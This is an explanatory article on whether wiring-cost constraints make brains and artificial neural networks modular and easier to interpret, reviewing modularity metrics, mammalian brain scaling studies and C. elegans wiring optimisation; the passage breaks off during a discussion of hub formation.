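# Do wiring-cost constraints make large neural networks modular, and does that make them easier to interpret?

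## The claim and the terms it uses

A neural network is a large set of simple units, called neurons, and the connections that carry signals between them. Brains are neural networks made of living cells. Artificial neural networks, which underlie modern AI systems, are computer programs based on the same idea.

In a brain, connections are expensive. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, list what an animal pays for them: the manufacture, the upkeep, the energy to send signals, and the delay. All of these grow with the number of connections and with their length. Neuroscientists since Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899 have suspected that the expense has a side effect, which is to push brains towards modularity, a division into groups of neurons with many connections inside each group and few between groups. (Larger mammalian brains, whose connections would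 have further to run, are also more sparsely connected and more tightly grouped.)

A training procedure adjusts an artificial network's connections until the outputs are good, and the developers mostly do not know how the finished network produces them. Modules might help, because engineers cope with complicated machines by studying one part at a time. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason to want modular networks. Penalizing connections might make artificial networks modular too, and therefore easier to interpret. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) presents a training method based on this hope.

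The claim has four links: connections have a cost; the cost produces structural modules; the structural modules do separate jobs; and separate jobs make the network easier to understand and audit. Any link can fail while the others hold. An artificial neuron has no position in space until somebody assigns it one, so distance may have no cost. A real cost might thin the network out evenly and produce no modules. Groups with dense internal wiring might all do a bit of everything. And a group might do a single job by a method that nobody can follow. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of a small network that learned modular addition (adding as on a clock face). People would do this with simple carries, but the network used a Fourier transform, a decomposition into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

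### Neurons, weights and wiring cost

An artificial neuron takes numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function to get its output. The weight is the strength of the connection. A large weight means strong influence, a negative weight means inhibition, and a weight of zero means there is in effect no connection. Neurons usually sit in layers, each feeding the next. Training changes the weights, which store almost everything the network learns.

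Wiring cost is what a network pays for its connections, usually the sum over connections of length, or of length times strength. The details vary. Clune and colleagues mainly used squared length, which makes one long connection dearer than several short ones that cover the same distance, and they also tried simply counting connections. *Seeing is Believing* uses length times the absolute value of the weight, and adds the result to the loss, the error score that training pushes down:

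total loss = task loss + λ · Σ (length × |weight|)

Here λ sets how expensive wiring is compared with mistakes on the task.

### Structural modularity and its score

Structural modularity is the degree to which a network divides into groups with many connections inside and few between. Counting the connections between groups is not enough to measure it, as Newman (2006), in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains: put every unit in one group and nothing crosses a border, which is a perfect result and a worthless one. A good division has fewer crossings than chance would give. The standard score, Q, is therefore the share of connections inside groups minus the share expected by chance. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, write it group by group:

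Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

L is the number of connections in the whole network, l is the number inside the group, and d is the sum of the connection counts of the units in the group. The squared term is the expected share of connections inside the group if one cut every connection in half and rejoined the loose ends at random.

For example, two triangles joined by one connection have 7 connections in total, so L = 7. Each triangle has 3 connections inside it, and its corners have 2, 2 and 3 connections, so d = 7. If each triangle is a group, each contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, so Q is about 0.36. Moving one end of the connection between the triangles into the other group lowers Q to 0.12, and putting everything in one group gives 0. For g groups of equal size, Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/g, which is 0.5 for two groups. When no division is specified, the Q of a network means the highest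 Q of any division of it.

That last convention can give a high Q to a network without groups, because there are so many possible divisions. Guimerà and colleagues considered a random network of 200 units in which every pair has a 2% chance of a connection, giving about 400 connections. The network has no groups by construction. Yet one can typically divide it into seven groups with about 36 connections inside each, whereas an arbitrary division into seven would have about 8. The Q of the first division is about 0.49, well above that of the two triangles.

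Random networks have the highest Q when they are sparse. McDiarmid and Skerman (2018) proved in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs* that the Q of a large random network approaches 1 when units have on average about one connection or fewer. With more connections, Q falls in proportion to one over the square root of the average number per unit. Agdur, Kamčev and Skerman (2023) showed in *Universal lower bound for community structure of sparse graphs* that any network meeting some mild conditions, random or not, has a Q at least that high, up to a constant factor.

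This complicates the claim about wiring cost. A cost on connections tends to remove them, which raises the highest Q a network can reach, whether or not any organisation has appeared. Reichardt and Bornholdt (2006), in *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection*, predicted that a random network's Q would be roughly 0.97 divided by the square root of its average number of connections per unit. By their formula, reducing that average from 16 to 4 raises Q from 0.24 to 0.49.

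A modularity score therefore has to be compared with a baseline. Reichardt and Bornholdt would call a network modular only if it scores above the random expectation, and McDiarmid and Skerman treat a comparison with random networks of the same density as the minimum. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) used a measure related to Q to compare trained networks with copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. The comparison can change the conclusion, since pruning (deleting weak weights) made some of the paper's small image classifiers easier to divide into clusters, but no easier relative to the shuffled copies.

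Even with a baseline, Q does not reliably distinguish networks with real groups from random ones. In *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity*, Zhang and Moore (2014) compared two networks of 5,000 units with an average of three connections per unit. In the random network, a search found a division with a Q of 0.391. The other network had real groups, but its true division scored only 0.333. A search of the second network does find a higher-scoring division, but then the two networks look about the same. Zhang and Moore propose checking whether many high-scoring divisions agree with one another.

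Q can also miss small modules. McDiarmid and Skerman describe a known limit on Q. If a separate piece of a network has fewer than √(2L) connections, the division with the highest Q treats it as one module, even when it consists of two dense clusters joined by a single link. The two triangles have 7 connections, including the link between them. If they are a separate piece of a network with 25 connections in total, √(2L) is about 7.07, so the division with the highest Q puts both triangles in one module.

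### Functional specialisation

Functional specialisation is the degree to which a group of units does a job that other groups do not. Q cannot show this because it is computed from the wiring alone. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, distinguish structural modularity from functional specialisation and base their account of the latter on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's. A functional module carries out part of a larger function, responds only to certain kinds of input, and has limited access to outside information. Other modules keep working if it is damaged. Experiments are needed to determine whether a high Q comes with any of these properties, and in Béna and Goodman's small networks a moderately high Q did not.

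### Terms from work on language models

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP layers, which are blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers, work on each token's stream separately. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this creates "virtual weights" between any two layers, so a late layer can directly use what an early one wrote, however many layers lie between them. A standard transformer therefore has nothing like the brain's wiring cost for connections between distant layers.

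Superposition concerns how networks store features, meaning properties of the input such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". It would be convenient if each neuron represented one feature. Such neurons are called monosemantic, but many real neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions (a layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 dimensions). Each feature has a direction, typically a pattern across many neurons. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so some overlap, and reading one feature picks up traces of others. The network can still work because few features are present at once. For example, a single neuron could hold two features, one as positive values and the other as negative values.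 Keeping only the positive or only the negative values then recovers each feature almost perfectly, as long as the two rarely occur together.

Polysemantic neurons can arise from superposition, but they also appear when features are orthogonal but not aligned with individual neurons. Both cases pose much the same problem for modules. Wiring-based measures sort neurons into groups, so if each feature is spread across many neurons and each neuron serves many features, even a clearly separated group may not contain a single whole feature.

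A circuit is the set of units and connections that carries out one behaviour. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) mentions an example that other researchers found by hand in an image classifier, where a group of neurons detects cars using neurons that detect parts of cars. Because a circuit is defined by its behaviour and a structural module by its wiring, one circuit may run through several modules or share neurons with other circuits. Calling something a circuit also implies that it causes the behaviour, so altering it should alter the behaviour. Räuker and colleagues reported in 2022 that many of the successes in finding circuits had involved toy models and intensive work by human experts.

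Ablation is the usual way to test such a claim. The experimenter switches off part of the network, for instance by setting its outputs to zero, and looks at what fails. A lesion is the equivalent in brains. A neuron that is active whenever a dog appears may not help the network recognize dogs, but if recognition gets worse when the neuron is switched off, the neuron was contributing. The result can depend on what else is switched off, because when two parts do the same work, removing just one of them may change nothing.

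Weight sparsity and routing sparsity are easy to confuse. Weight sparsity means that most connection weights are zero for every input, so the network has fewer connections, which affects Q as already described. Routing sparsity is a property of mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, whose layers contain many sub-networks, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and routing is sparser when it picks a smaller fraction of them. This limits how many connections are in use at a time but doesn't remove any. Each expert can be as densely connected as any other network, and one that is idle for this token may run for the next.

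### Four checks on a supposed module

A good-looking diagram is not enough evidence for the whole chain. The same four checks apply to a brain region, a cluster of artificial neurons or an expert in a language model.

1. An analyst can locate the part without knowing the answer. Choosing the neurons that respond most to dogs and then announcing a dog module does not count. Newman gives a good example from outside neuroscience. From nothing but a record of friendships in a karate club, an algorithm divided the members exactly as a later quarrel did. The method must also be able to report that there are no parts to find.

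2. Removing the part harms its own job and little else. Removing neurons often does some damage, so this check needs a control as well. Hod and colleagues compare each cluster with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

3. The part works through a small, known set of inputs and outputs. Béna and Goodman designed a task in which two modules each see one handwritten digit, and the right answer depends on both. A modular solution needs each module to tell the other only whether its digit is odd or even. Anyone watching that one bit would know everything that passed between them. The residual stream makes this hard to achieve in a transformer, since any later layer can read what a part writes there.

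4. The account of the part predicts behaviour on new inputs. Sharkey and colleagues make successful prediction, "even on arbitrary inputs", part of what they mean by understanding a network. An explanation that passes is more likely to be faithful, that is, to describe what the model really computes and not merely something that gives the same answers on familiar cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that a mechanistic explanation always concerns a particular behaviour and a particular range of examples, so the new inputs should include some unlike those that suggested the explanation.

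The check on prediction is the easiest to skip, because a plausible description already feels like an explanation. Shi and colleagues report a cautionary example from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A part that passes only the checks on location and removal is still useful because a developer could switch it off, but it would be hard to audit because nobody could say in advance what it would do.

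## How mammalian brains are wired as they grow

Some mammals have brains nearly 20,000 times the volume of others', and the large brains cannot simply be wired as enlarged copies of the small ones. Growth here means the increase in brain size from species to species, not over one animal's life. Suppose every neuron connected to a fixed fraction f of the N neurons in its brain. Each neuron would have fN connections and the whole brain fN², so ten times the neurons would need a hundred times the connections. The connections would also be longer. If volume is proportional to the number of neurons, distances grow as the cube root of N and the total length of wiring grows as N to the power 7/3, so ten times the neurons would need about 215 times the wiring.

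In real brains, f, the fraction of other neurons that each neuron connects to, falls as the brain grows. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* (Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag, 2020) gives a rough estimate for humans of 10 billion neurons, each with 10,000 synapses (junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another). The figure of 10 billion fits the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, while the whole brain has at least 87 billion neurons. With these estimates, the chance that a neuron connects to any particular other neuron is about one in a million. To connect to one in a hundred of the others, a cortical neuron would need 100 million synapses, 10,000 times as many as it has.

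How fast f falls as brains get larger depends on what stays constant. According to Changeux and colleagues, the number of synapses per neuron is about the same in brains of all sizes, because there is no room for more. A human brain has about 14 times as many neurons as a macaque's, so on this account two randomly chosen human neurons are about 14 times less likely to be connected. In *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling*, Changizi (2001) instead keeps the number of synapses per cubic millimetre constant, while neurons become less densely packed in larger brains. On that assumption f falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the cube root of the volume of the cortex's grey matter. Ten times the grey matter holds about 4.6 times the neurons, each with 2.2 times the synapses, so f drops to 46% of its former value.

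Neurons can be sparsely wired and still be only a few steps apart. Changizi estimates that the network diameter, the number of steps it takes to cross the network, is around two regardless of brain size. With the rough human figures, two steps reach at most 100 million neurons, or 1% of the cortex, but three could reach them all. Nearby neurons are also more likely to be directly connected. Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003), in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, put the chance at about one in a hundred for two neurons in the same millimetre-wide column of cortex, and one in a million for neurons far apart.

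Cajal attributed the shapes of neurons to "laws of conservation for time, space, and material", and later measurements show how tight these constraints are. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 100,000 neurons, 100 million synapses and 4 kilometres of axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals away. According to Laughlin and Sejnowski, sending signals along axons uses more than a third of the energy supplied to this tissue. Thinner axons take up less space but carry signals more slowly.

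Ringo argued in *Neuronal Interconnection as a Function of Brain Size* (1991) that larger brains must be less thoroughly connected. As Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021) explain in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, a brain that gains neurons soon runs out of space for the axons needed to keep them as thoroughly connected. Testing this argument required measuring the space available for axons.

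### How much room long connections take

The grey matter of the cortex contains cell bodies, synapses and short local axons. The white matter underneath consists of long axons that connect distant parts of the cortex. Zhang and Sejnowski's *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter of cerebral cortex* (2000) compared the volumes of the two tissues in 59 species and found that white matter volume scales as grey matter volume to the power 1.23.

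Laughlin and Sejnowski offer a possible explanation for how white matter scales with grey-matter volume, G. Suppose each square millimetre of cortex sends out a fixed number of long axons of fixed thickness. The number of long axons is then proportional to the cortex's area, which grows as G to the power 0.90 because the cortex is slightly thicker in larger brains. The axons' average length grows with the width of the brain, as G to the power 1/3. White-matter volume should therefore grow as G to the power 1.23, the sum of the two exponents. If the cortex were equally thick in every species, the exponent would be 4/3.

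On this account, the number of long axons rises roughly in step with grey matter, while the number of pairs of neurons they might connect rises much faster. White matter can therefore take up a growing share of the brain even as any two distant neurons become less likely to be connected. Assuming a fixed number of axons per square millimetre may even overestimate the number of long axons in larger brains. Ardesch and colleagues cite a 2010 finding by Herculano-Houzel and colleagues that a smaller fraction of cortical neurons send axons into the white matter in larger brains.

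The broadest survey so far gives a lower exponent. Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species*, fitted this line to scans of 201 animals:

log₁₀(white) = 1.16 × log₁₀(grey) − 1.45

An exponent of 1.16 means that ten times the grey matter comes with about 14.5 times the white matter. Simple proportion would give 10 times, and the 4/3 rule would give 21.5 times. The exponent is almost exactly halfway between 1 (simple proportion) and 4/3, although Puxeddu and colleagues describe their result as close to 4/3.

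Smaller surveys of primates also found exponents below 4/3. Smaers and colleagues (2010), in *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement*, found 1.18. Ardesch and colleagues found 1.10 in 14 species, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.21, which narrowly includes 1, the exponent for simple proportion.

The exponent of 1.16 is an average over branches of the mammals that do not all follow the same rule, so there may be no single exponent to find. Mota, dos Santos and colleagues concluded in *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* (2019) that white matter follows different curves in different branches, and they attributed the ratio of white to grey matter to the way the cortex folds. In hoofed animals such as giraffes and deer, white matter does not grow disproportionately. Rodents and primates also differ in how much cortex a neuron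 takes up. By the exponents in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* (2013), by Ventura-Antunes and colleagues, ten times the cortical neurons comes with about 45 times the cortical volume in rodents and about 9 times in primates.

The constraint on long connections is easiest to see in the corpus callosum, the main bundle of axons between the two halves of the brain. Ardesch and colleagues compared its cross-sectional area with the surface area of the cortex. A galago, a small primate, has 1 cm² of corpus callosum for every 90 cm² of cortex, a chimpanzee has 1 cm² for every 132 cm², and a human has 1 cm² for every 211 cm².

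All this is good evidence that wiring constrains brains, and that larger brains connect their neurons more sparsely. It is not evidence of modules, because we cannot tell from the volume of white matter whether the connections thinned out evenly.

### How connections fall off with distance

Tract tracing shows which connections are scarce. An experimenter injects a dye into one area of an animal's cortex. Axons that end there take up the dye and carry it back to their cell bodies, so the dyed cells show where the area's inputs come from and how far they travel. In *A Predictive Network Model of Cerebral Cortical Connectivity Based on a Distance Rule* (2013), Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues used counts of more than 6.4 million dyed neurons in macaques. The number of axons fell exponentially with their length d:

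number of axons of length d ∝ e^(−λd)

In the macaque, λ is 0.19 per millimetre, so the number of axons falls to 37% of its previous value with every additional 5.2 mm. The average axon length under this rule is also 5.2 mm.

*Spatial Embedding and Wiring Cost Constrain the Functional Layout* (Horvát, Gămănuț and colleagues, 2016) reports the same pattern in the mouse, from 13 injections and about 2 million dyed neurons. There λ is 0.78 per millimetre, so the average axon length is about 1.3 mm. Macaque axons are about four times as long, but macaque cortical areas are nearly six times as far apart (26 mm on average, against 4.5 mm), so the macaque's axons are shorter relative to the size of its brain. In the mouse, the density of axons at the average distance between areas is about 3% of the density at the shortest distances, compared with about 0.7% in the macaque.

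The macaque's areas are almost as densely linked as the mouse's. Of all the possible one-way links between areas, 66% exist in the macaque and 68% in the mouse. The main change is in the strength of the links, which ranges over five orders of magnitude in the macaque. Horvát and colleagues predict that long links in the human cortex are weaker still, possibly weak enough to make people more vulnerable to diseases that disconnect parts of the brain. This remains a prediction because tracing is invasive.

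Two species are also limited evidence for a general rule. Horvát and colleagues measured distances across a flattened cortex in the mouse but through the white matter in the macaque, so the two sets of distances are not quite comparable. A separate set of injections, covering connections of up to 1.5 mm within the grey matter, avoids most of this mismatch. At that scale, the number of connections falls almost equally fast with distance in the two species, with λ at 4.61 per millimetre in the mouse and 4.46 in the macaque.

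To find out how much distance alone explains, Horvát and colleagues generated random networks that obey the rule. A program draws a length from the exponential distribution, picks at random a pair of areas that far apart, and adds a connection between them. It repeats this until the network is as dense as the real one. A pair picked repeatedly gets a stronger connection. The generated networks resemble the real ones in several ways. For example, each pattern of connections among three areas occurs about as often, and the networks also have a densely connected core.

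This recipe includes no information about what any area does and no instruction to form groups. But when most axons are short, nearby areas are more densely connected than distant ones, so a search for modules will tend to return clusters of neighbours. A fair test of whether brains are modular should therefore compare them with random networks that have the same density and the same bias toward short connections. Otherwise, the modules it finds may only reflect the fact that most axons are short.

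### Modules in 103 species

Diffusion MRI allows comparisons across far more species than tracing does, because it works on dead brains and needs no injections. The scanner measures the movement of water, which travels more easily along bundles of axons than across them. Tractography software then draws lines, called streamlines, along the likely paths of the bundles. Researchers use the number of streamlines between two regions as a measure of the strength of their connection.

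With this method, Ardesch and colleagues found that wiring is more local in larger primate brains. They divided each half of the cortex into 50 regions and looked at connections within each half. In the galago, 52% of all possible connections exist, compared with 31 to 37% in great apes, including humans. Connections shorter than a fifth of the brain's length make up 36% of the total in the galago, 41% in chimpanzees and 60% in humans. In larger brains, two regions connected to the same third region are also more often connected to each other, even when brains are compared at the same number of connections. This is a sign of grouping, but it doesn't show that the cortex is divided into modules.

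Changeux and colleagues hypothesized that larger brains would be more modular. Puxeddu and colleagues tested how modules relate to brain size using the Mammalian MRI database, which contains scans of animals that died in Israeli zoos or in the wild. After removing outliers, they had 201 animals from 103 species, with brain volumes from 0.08 to 1,597 cm³. There is no atlas of matching regions for animals as different as bats and antelopes, so an algorithm divided each brain into 200 regions, 100 on each side, by grouping streamline end points that lay close together.

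The search for modules used a version of Q with an adjustable resolution:

Q(γ) = Σ (W − γP)

The sum runs over pairs of regions in the same module. W is the strength of their connection, P is the strength expected by chance, and γ controls the size of the modules, with a low γ producing a few large modules and a high γ many small ones. Nobody knows which scale is right for a brain, and several may be, so Puxeddu and colleagues ran the search at about 500 values of γ. For each pair of regions, they then computed the share of the resulting divisions that put both in the same module. This share, the co-classification probability, is high for regions that belong together at most scales.

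Their main results are correlations of correlations, which makes them easy to misread. Within each brain, they first correlated co-classification with some property of each pair of regions, such as the strength of the connection between them. They then correlated the resulting number, one per animal, with brain volume across all 201 animals. The first three rows of the table come from this procedure, and the other rows are simple measures of each brain.

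| Measure in each brain | Correlation with brain volume |
|---|---|
| How closely shared modules follow the strength of connections | 0.60 |
| How closely shared modules follow the cost of connections (strength × length) | 0.62 |
| How closely shared modules follow the distance between regions | −0.44 |
| Density of connections inside modules | 0.47 |
| Share of the longest 5% of connections that run between modules | 0.35 |
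| Tendency of modules to span both halves of the brain | 0.08 (not significant) |

In every species, strongly connected regions tend to share a module, as expected, because the search for modules looks for groups of strongly connected regions. The new finding is that this tendency is more pronounced in larger brains, which is what the 0.60 means. It does not mean that larger brains have stronger connections. Regions that share a module are also usually close together in every species, and the −0.44 means that this tendency too is more pronounced in larger brains, so their modules are more compact.

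Connections inside a module are short, but they have so many streamlines that their wiring cost, measured as strength times length, is still higher than that of connections between modules. In larger brains, more of the wiring cost is inside modules, and more of the longest connections join one module to another.

In three mathematical models of communication, signals in these networks also travel more easily within a module than between modules, and the difference grows with brain volume (correlations of 0.44 to 0.50). If real signals behave this way, large brains come closer to meeting the third of the four checks, that a part works through limited inputs and outputs. But the models only calculate what the wiring would allow, and nobody recorded activity in these brains.

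Puxeddu and colleagues tested whether the correlations held under several controls. They compared the networks at equal densities of 5, 10 and 15% of possible connections. They repeated the analysis with one randomly chosen animal per species, so that species with several scans would not dominate. They also controlled for ancestry, because related animals tend to have brains of similar size. Controlling for ancestry weakened some of the correlations, but they remained significant.

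### Does a larger brain have a higher Q?

The results in the table are better evidence that modules become denser and more compact as brain volume increases than that the whole network becomes more sharply divided. Puxeddu and colleagues write that brain networks become progressively more modular with volume, but none of the six measures is Q, and none can substitute for it. Denser connections inside modules need not raise Q, which subtracts the share of connections expected there by chance.

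Puxeddu and colleagues compared their module measures with results obtained by shuffling which regions belonged to which modules. This comparison shows that the modules are related to the wiring, but not that the wiring is more modular than short connections alone would make it. Their analysis of communication used a stricter baseline, random networks that keep each brain's geometry and approximate connection lengths. Because the module analysis lacked that baseline, the distance rule could explain much of its result. If connections fall off more steeply with distance, relative to brain size, in a larger brain, as they do in the macaque compared with the mouse, any method that groups strongly connected regions will find tighter clusters of neighbours there.

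The search also could not have shown that a brain has no modules, because Puxeddu and colleagues kept only resolutions that gave at least two modules in every species. This is a reasonable way to compare modules that are assumed to exist, and other studies have found modules in macaques, cats, mice and rats. But it leaves half of the first check unmet, and a search for high Q can find groups even in random networks.

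Dividing every brain into 200 regions makes the networks easier to compare, because they all have the same number of units. But an average region then occupies about 0.4 cubic millimetres in the smallest brain and 8 cubic centimetres in the largest. The method cannot detect modules inside a region, and the regions of a large brain have far more room for them. It also cannot detect new areas, although Changeux and colleagues cite recent maps with 129 cortical areas in the macaque and more than 180 in each half of the human cortex. Using a fixed number of regions could therefore hide a real increase in modularity as easily as it could create a false one.

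Tractography agrees reasonably well with tract tracing, but Ardesch and colleagues note that it misses some real bundles and reports others that don't exist. These errors would matter most if they varied with brain size, and the scan settings did. Small brains were scanned for about 48 hours in a stronger magnet and large ones for about 25 minutes in a weaker one, with pixels scaled to brain size. The group that made the scans tested the effect of these settings and found close agreement with mouse data from elsewhere. Still, if the software missed long bundles more often in large brains, that error would make modules there look compact.

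Puxeddu and colleagues could not tell which parts of the brain drive the trend, or whether a module is visual, motor or neither, because the regions do not correspond from one species to another. Their study therefore provides evidence on the first two links of the claim about wiring cost, but almost none on the third, that structural modules do separate jobs. Even the evidence on the second link comes from comparing species that differ in much besides the cost of their connections, such as how the cortex folds, whereas simulated evolution can vary that cost alone.

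### What stays the same

In an earlier study of the same collection of brains, *Conservation of brain connectivity and wiring across the mammalian class* (2020), Assaf and colleagues stressed how little changes with size. They measured the shortest path between each pair of regions, counting strong connections as short steps. The average path grows by only 40% while brain volume grows ten-thousandfold, according to Faskowitz, Puxeddu and colleagues in *Connectome topology of mammalian brains and its relationship to taxonomy and phylogeny* (2023). Assaf and colleagues proposed that more connections within each half of the brain compensate for fewer between the halves, so that overall connectivity remains similar. Faskowitz, Puxeddu and colleagues likewise found that larger brains have fewer connections between the halves and more within them.

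Connectivity can be conserved even as modules become tighter, because a few well-placed long connections can keep the average number of steps between regions low when most of the wiring is local. This fits the finding that the longest connections in large brains increasingly run between modules. Connectivity is also conserved only between regions, so two human neurons can be far less likely to connect than two macaque neurons even though the large regions containing them are equally well linked.

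Ardesch and colleagues found that in larger primate brains, paths get longer and the balance of connections shifts strongly towards short ones. But Faskowitz and colleagues found that the proportions of short, medium and long connections are relatively consistent across a wider collection of mammals. The difference may come partly from method, since Ardesch and colleagues left out connections between the two halves of the brain, and partly from primates themselves, whose white matter also scales differently from that of rodents. Nobody has yet analysed both sets of brains in the same way. The shift towards short connections is well supported in primates but less certain for mammals in general.

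Wiring cost alone does little to explain why paths in the brain are short. Raj and Chen (2011), in *The Wiring Economy Principle*, found that the human brain has a lower wiring cost than almost any comparable random network, but that a network with much longer paths and without most of the connections between the brain's two halves would have an even lower one.

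## What wiring economy leaves unexplained in brains

Given a map of a brain's connections, one can look for a version with a lower wiring cost in two ways: keep the neurons in place and change which ones connect, or keep the connections and move the neurons. Raj and Chen found their lower-cost human network by changing connections, but they also tried holding the connections fixed and moving the regions over a sphere until the wiring cost stopped falling. From any random start, the lobes ended up in the right places relative to one another, though the arrangement inside the lobes varied. Minimizing wiring cost therefore roughly reproduces the brain's layout when the connections are fixed, but it does not reproduce the brain's connections when the layout is fixed. This is a difficulty for the claim that wiring cost makes brains modular, because modules are a property of the connections.

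The result is also sensitive to small changes in the connections. After Raj and Chen rewired 5% of them at random, the layout with the lowest wiring cost no longer resembled a brain. Tractography also misses some bundles and falsely detects others. A firmer test needs an animal whose wiring is known neuron by neuron.

### How cheap the worm's wiring is

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm, about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons. Its neurons have the same positions and connections in every individual, and biologists have mapped them with electron microscopes. Most studies leave out the 20 neurons of the throat, which form a nearly separate system.

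Beth Chen, David Hall and Dmitri Chklovskii (2006), in *Wiring optimization can relate neuronal structure and function*, held the connections of the worm *C. elegans* fixed and calculated the neuron positions that would minimize wiring cost. Most neurons were close to their calculated positions, but some were far away. The match was best when the cost of a connection was defined as the square of its length, according to *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network* (2015).

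Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, found that rearranging neurons or brain areas could shorten the total wiring. Their program took 277 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and repeatedly exchanged the positions of three at a time. It favoured changes that shortened the wiring, but early in the search it also accepted some that lengthened it, to avoid settling on a poor layout too soon. The best layout it found needed 48% less wire than the real worm. The same procedure saved 32% among 95 areas of the macaque cortex. Large areas cannot really trade places with small ones, so Kaiser and Hilgetag also tried allowing only swaps between areas whose sizes differed by at most 5%, which still saved 12.5%.

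These findings about the worm contradict each other less than they seem to. Most neurons can be near the positions that minimize their wiring while a minority with long connections account for much of the excess wire. The methods also differ. Kaiser and Hilgetag used plain length and gave every connection its own straight wire, but most worm neurons make all their contacts along just one or two long fibres. Counting a shared fibre many times overstates the wire in use, and perhaps also the amount that rearranging the neurons would save. But their analysis let neurons move only into positions that other neurons had vacated, and free placement might have saved more.

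Wiring economy better explains the layout of small groups of closely linked areas. For 11 areas in the macaque's prefrontal cortex, Kaiser and Hilgetag found no arrangement that used less wiring than the real one, and for a set of 18 prefrontal areas, rearrangement reduced wiring by 10%. Excess wiring appears mainly when the network includes connections between distant parts of the brain. *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics* (2023) also found excess wiring in humans, with a more economical arrangement for each of 280 young adults.

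Long connections must therefore provide some benefit that justifies the extra wire. Kaiser and Hilgetag left the worm's neurons in place and replaced the real connections with the shortest possible ones that still held the network together. This removed up to 90% of the wire, but signals then needed many more steps to cross the network, since every path had to run from neighbour to neighbour. Minimizing the wire also made the network more clustered. Two neurons connected to the same third neuron were connected to each other 43% of the time, compared with 17% in the real worm.

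Kaiser and Hilgetag concluded that evolution had accepted longer wiring in exchange for shorter paths. Real nervous systems score close to 0 on a scale where 0 is the shortest average path possible for a given number of connections and 1 is the longest. But networks of the worm's size with randomly placed connections scored 0.02, so a network gets short paths almost automatically once it has a fair number of long connections. The worm's low score is therefore weak evidence that evolution selected for short paths.

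### Modules that neither cost nor speed accounts for

Pan, Sinha and Chatterjee (2009), in *Mesoscopic organization reveals the constraints governing Caenorhabditis elegans nervous system*, searched the worm's wiring for modules. Their best division had six modules and a modularity (Q) of 0.49. This is well above the average of 0.26 they found after shuffling the connections while keeping the number each neuron had.

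The shuffling ignored distance, so the modules might still have been just clusters of neighbours. Pan and colleagues found that neurons in the same module do tend to be close together, but 7 of the 15 pairs of modules overlap so much that they are not significantly separated along the body. Treating the worm's ganglia, which are anatomical clumps of neurons, as the modules gives a Q of only 0.20. Descent explains even less, because neurons in the same module are only slightly more closely related than neurons in different ones, based on the known ancestry of every neuron, cell division by cell division.

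The boundaries between modules are less certain. When Pan and colleagues used a different search algorithm, they found three modules instead of six, with a Q of 0.43, and the two divisions only partly matched in how they grouped neurons. Another team found four modules in almost the same wiring data. Zhang and Moore proposed judging modules by how well high-scoring divisions agree. By that standard, the worm's neurons form real groups, but the boundaries between them are unclear.

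Pan and colleagues next found that the worm's nervous system is not a good compromise between using little wire and keeping paths short. Shuffled networks with equally short paths needed much less wire, even when they counted only the distance from each neuron to its farthest partner, which allows for shared fibres and, if anything, underestimates the wire. They suggest that the missing factor is information processing. A worm has to send particular stimuli to particular muscles, and a network that was merely fast would arouse everything at once. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it by elimination and did not build a network to meet that requirement and check whether it had the worm's modules.

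### A trade-off that produces modules and hubs

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs*, did build networks to order, and came to a more favourable view of economy. They fixed the positions of 276 worm neurons and, separately, of 103 macaque cortical areas. They also fixed the number of connections. A program then chose the connections to minimize a weighted sum:

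α × total wiring length + (1 − α) × average number of steps between units

Both quantities are first scaled to comparable sizes. With α at 0 only short paths matter, and with α at 1 only wire matters.

When only short paths matter, the best arrangement for a sparse network such as the worm's is one hub, a neuron connected to all the others, which puts every pair within two steps. The remaining connections are random. With even a small penalty on wire length, the hub is the neuron with the smallest total distance to all the others, which in the worm is in the head, and the remaining connections link neighbours. A larger penalty removes the hub's longest connections, and several regional hubs replace the single one. The networks then look most like real nervous systems, with local clusters, a few well-connected hubs and some links between distant parts. When only wire length matters, the hubs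 disappear.

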